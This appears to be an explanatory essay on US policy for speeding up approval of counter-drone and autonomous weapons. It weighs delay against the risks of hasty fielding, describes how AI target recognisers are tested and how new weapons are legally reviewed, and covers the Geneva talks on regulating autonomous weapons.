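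ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* sets out the memo's main instructions. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If another service or agency has accepted a test result or safety measure, approvers must use it to speed up their own decision. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the joint task force that coordinates counter-drone work. According to the department's press release, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have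 the necessary information, and the memo authorises no compromise of public safety.

The rule against repeat reviews makes sense for hardware. If the Navy has shown that a gun's firing circuit is safe, the Army learns little by testing an identical circuit again. The rule suits a recogniser less well, because only tests can show whether retraining has created a new risk. A change of location raises the same problem. A gun might have the same configuration and task at a desert base and at a base beside a town, but the birds, aircraft and buildings around it would differ. It would be reviewed again only if approvers counted the new location as a different use.

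Interim approvals depend on how much testing has been done. After thirty independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that a weapon fails less than about 10 per cent of the time. Approvers might disagree about whether that is manageable. They can make an early approval much safer by attaching conditions, such as confining the gun to a sector facing away from the road.

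Hegseth reissued the memo in a "corrected copy" dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The new copy removed a line saying that a deputy general counsel would help coordinate "a fielding review". According to a footnote, the edits remove references to that lawyer's post. The deletion therefore does not prove that the department has abolished fielding reviews, but it leaves unclear who coordinates them.

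The military's safety standard already requires someone to accept a weapon's remaining risk in writing. Under the memo, those who refuse must file additional paperwork with a task force whose purpose is to get counter-drone equipment into use. This gives officials who doubt the evidence a new reason to approve.

The Pentagon is also reorganising how it tests autonomous weapons. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Until the command begins operating, one joint task force handles the operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project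 Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Combining testing with training and deployment brings testers close to the troops who will use a weapon, which should make trials more realistic, but it also puts pressure on testers to pass weapons that their own organisation is waiting to deploy.

### Can delay cost more lives than haste?

The argument for fast approval is that people also die while a useful weapon waits for it. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The 1991 Scud attack at Dhahran gives this argument some support, because the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the missile killed 28 soldiers.

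Delay can also harm civilians. Drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a UN report cited in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A defence that stopped such drones would protect bystanders as well as troops.

Senator Ruben Gallego argued against haste in a letter to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11, warning that an update that cut safeguards or disrupted rigorous reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that the United States could lose its bases in an allied country after an accident there, so an enemy might deliberately provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. He also asked whether the department had assigned staff to prevent civilian harm from such weapons. According to Military Times, the department's inspector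 general had found in May that its civilian-harm programme had lost staff and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. The military's incentive to do this protects crews more than bystanders, because troops have good reason to reject a gun that jams or misses, but less reason to notice one that hits its targets and sometimes also hits a passer-by.

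Whether to keep testing a weapon depends on how many people would die during the delay and how many lives the tests would save. In a hypothetical case, drones kill two people a month at a base in a war zone, and a new gun would prevent half of those deaths. Six more months of testing would therefore lead to six more deaths at the base. If the extra tests have a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would have killed 20 bystanders, they save two lives on average, so the army should field the gun early. At a base where drones have killed nobody, the same delay would lead to almost no deaths, so the extra tests are worth the wait.

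Fielding a weapon quickly is therefore harder to justify at home in peacetime than where people are already dying, yet the counter-drone memo is meant to protect American airspace. Weighing speed against risk also requires knowing the probability of a hidden fault, which the missing tests would have measured. If the people who want the weapon estimate that probability, they will tend to favour speed.

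Congressional auditors surveyed ten officials from AI projects, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems operationally, KJZZ reports. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the department's principles for responsible AI are based on a memo rather than a binding instruction. The Senate's draft defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. According to NOTUS, it would also require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

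### Legal reviews of new weapons

International law also requires many states to review a weapon before they use it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war, any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty binds more than 170 states, including Britain, Russia, Ukraine and China, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not parties. The United States has nevertheless reviewed new weapons since the 1970s under its own policy. For weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

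Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. For a weapon with a recogniser, the answer to the last question depends on test results. The same recogniser can be precise where targets are common and mostly wrong in a crowded town, so a lawyer could reasonably approve the weapon for an open plain and forbid it in the town. Without results from both settings, the lawyer would have to rely on the manufacturer's description.

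Britain gives this work to military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence. They review a weapon at several points during procurement, so their objections can still affect the design. They also consider how the law is likely to develop, since a weapon may stay in service for decades. The lawyers are separate from the team buying the weapon, but both answer to the same ministry, which does not routinely publish the reviews.

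Article 36 sets no deadline, requires no test and provides for no inspector. States do not have to show their reviews to anyone. Russia had a duty to review the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, for example, but other countries cannot find out whether it did or what its lawyers knew about the drone's accuracy. It is also debatable whether software that only recommends targets counts as a "means or method of warfare" and needs review at all.

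Software that keeps learning is even harder to review. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that certification becomes less certain if a weapon keeps adapting after the tests, especially when an enemy can manipulate the data it learns from. A review would cover only the version that existed that day, unless the state froze the software or repeated the review after each change.

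### Ban, regulate or test?

The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 that states should prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and limit the targets, duration, area and setting of all others. Before the November 2026 talks in Geneva, it called on states to draft binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones.

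Any ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test of predictability. Image-recognition software that has stopped learning is predictable in the sense that it gives the same answer whenever it is shown the same image, but its developers cannot list its answers to new images. Weapons that keep learning in the field would be the clearest candidates for a ban. For other weapons, states would have to agree on how much evidence is enough and which surroundings it must cover.

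American officials have long argued that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. An army may not attack civilians, fire indiscriminately or cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain, whatever weapon it uses. On this view, a treaty restricting autonomous weapons could ban some that would spare civilians, and NSPM-11 says AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". But these general rules set no acceptable error rate and don't require anyone to publish test results, so a commander can follow them in good faith while relying on a recogniser that nobody has tested in the town where it is used.

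Others think strict testing would protect people better than a ban. Cummings has proposed "meaningful human certification" of a weapon's performance in place of the usual demand for meaningful human control. Military Times reports that at a congressional hearing in September, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to consider not only how autonomous a system is but also whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. A ban on autonomy might prohibit a ship's gun that fires safely over open sea while allowing decision-support software that sends bad targets to a hurried analyst.

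Testing has limits as a substitute for a ban. Feasible trials cannot rule out rare failures, and states are unlikely to show their results to rivals. Accuracy tests also do not protect civilians whom an army chooses to attack. But a ban is also hard to verify, because a drone that lets its operator choose targets can look identical to one that chooses them itself. States can also combine the two approaches by banning weapons that no test can adequately cover and requiring tests for the rest.

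In September 2026, states at talks in Geneva agreed on elements of a definition of autonomous weapons, which could affect which weapons must be tested. On the chair's reading, these elements depend on what a system can do, while the American directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use. A drone that could choose its own targets, but that the military meant to use only against targets picked by an operator, might therefore escape senior review in the United States and still count as autonomous on the chair's reading. Under both the directive and the chair's reading, naming only a type of tank does not count as selecting a target.

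In November, more than 120 countries met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, and that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any of them could block a treaty. The conference gave negotiators two more years, until 2028, to draw up proposals, and left open whether the rules would be binding. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that the decision "does not provide the urgent action needed to agree new rules".

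Negotiators may find testing one of the easier subjects to agree on, because the American directive already requires realistic trials, retesting after changes and monitoring in service. A shared duty to test could mean little if each government chose its own test scenes, set its own acceptable failure rate and kept the results secret. The harder questions are whether the rules would set a minimum standard of evidence, and whether anyone outside the government that owns the weapon would be allowed to see that evidence.
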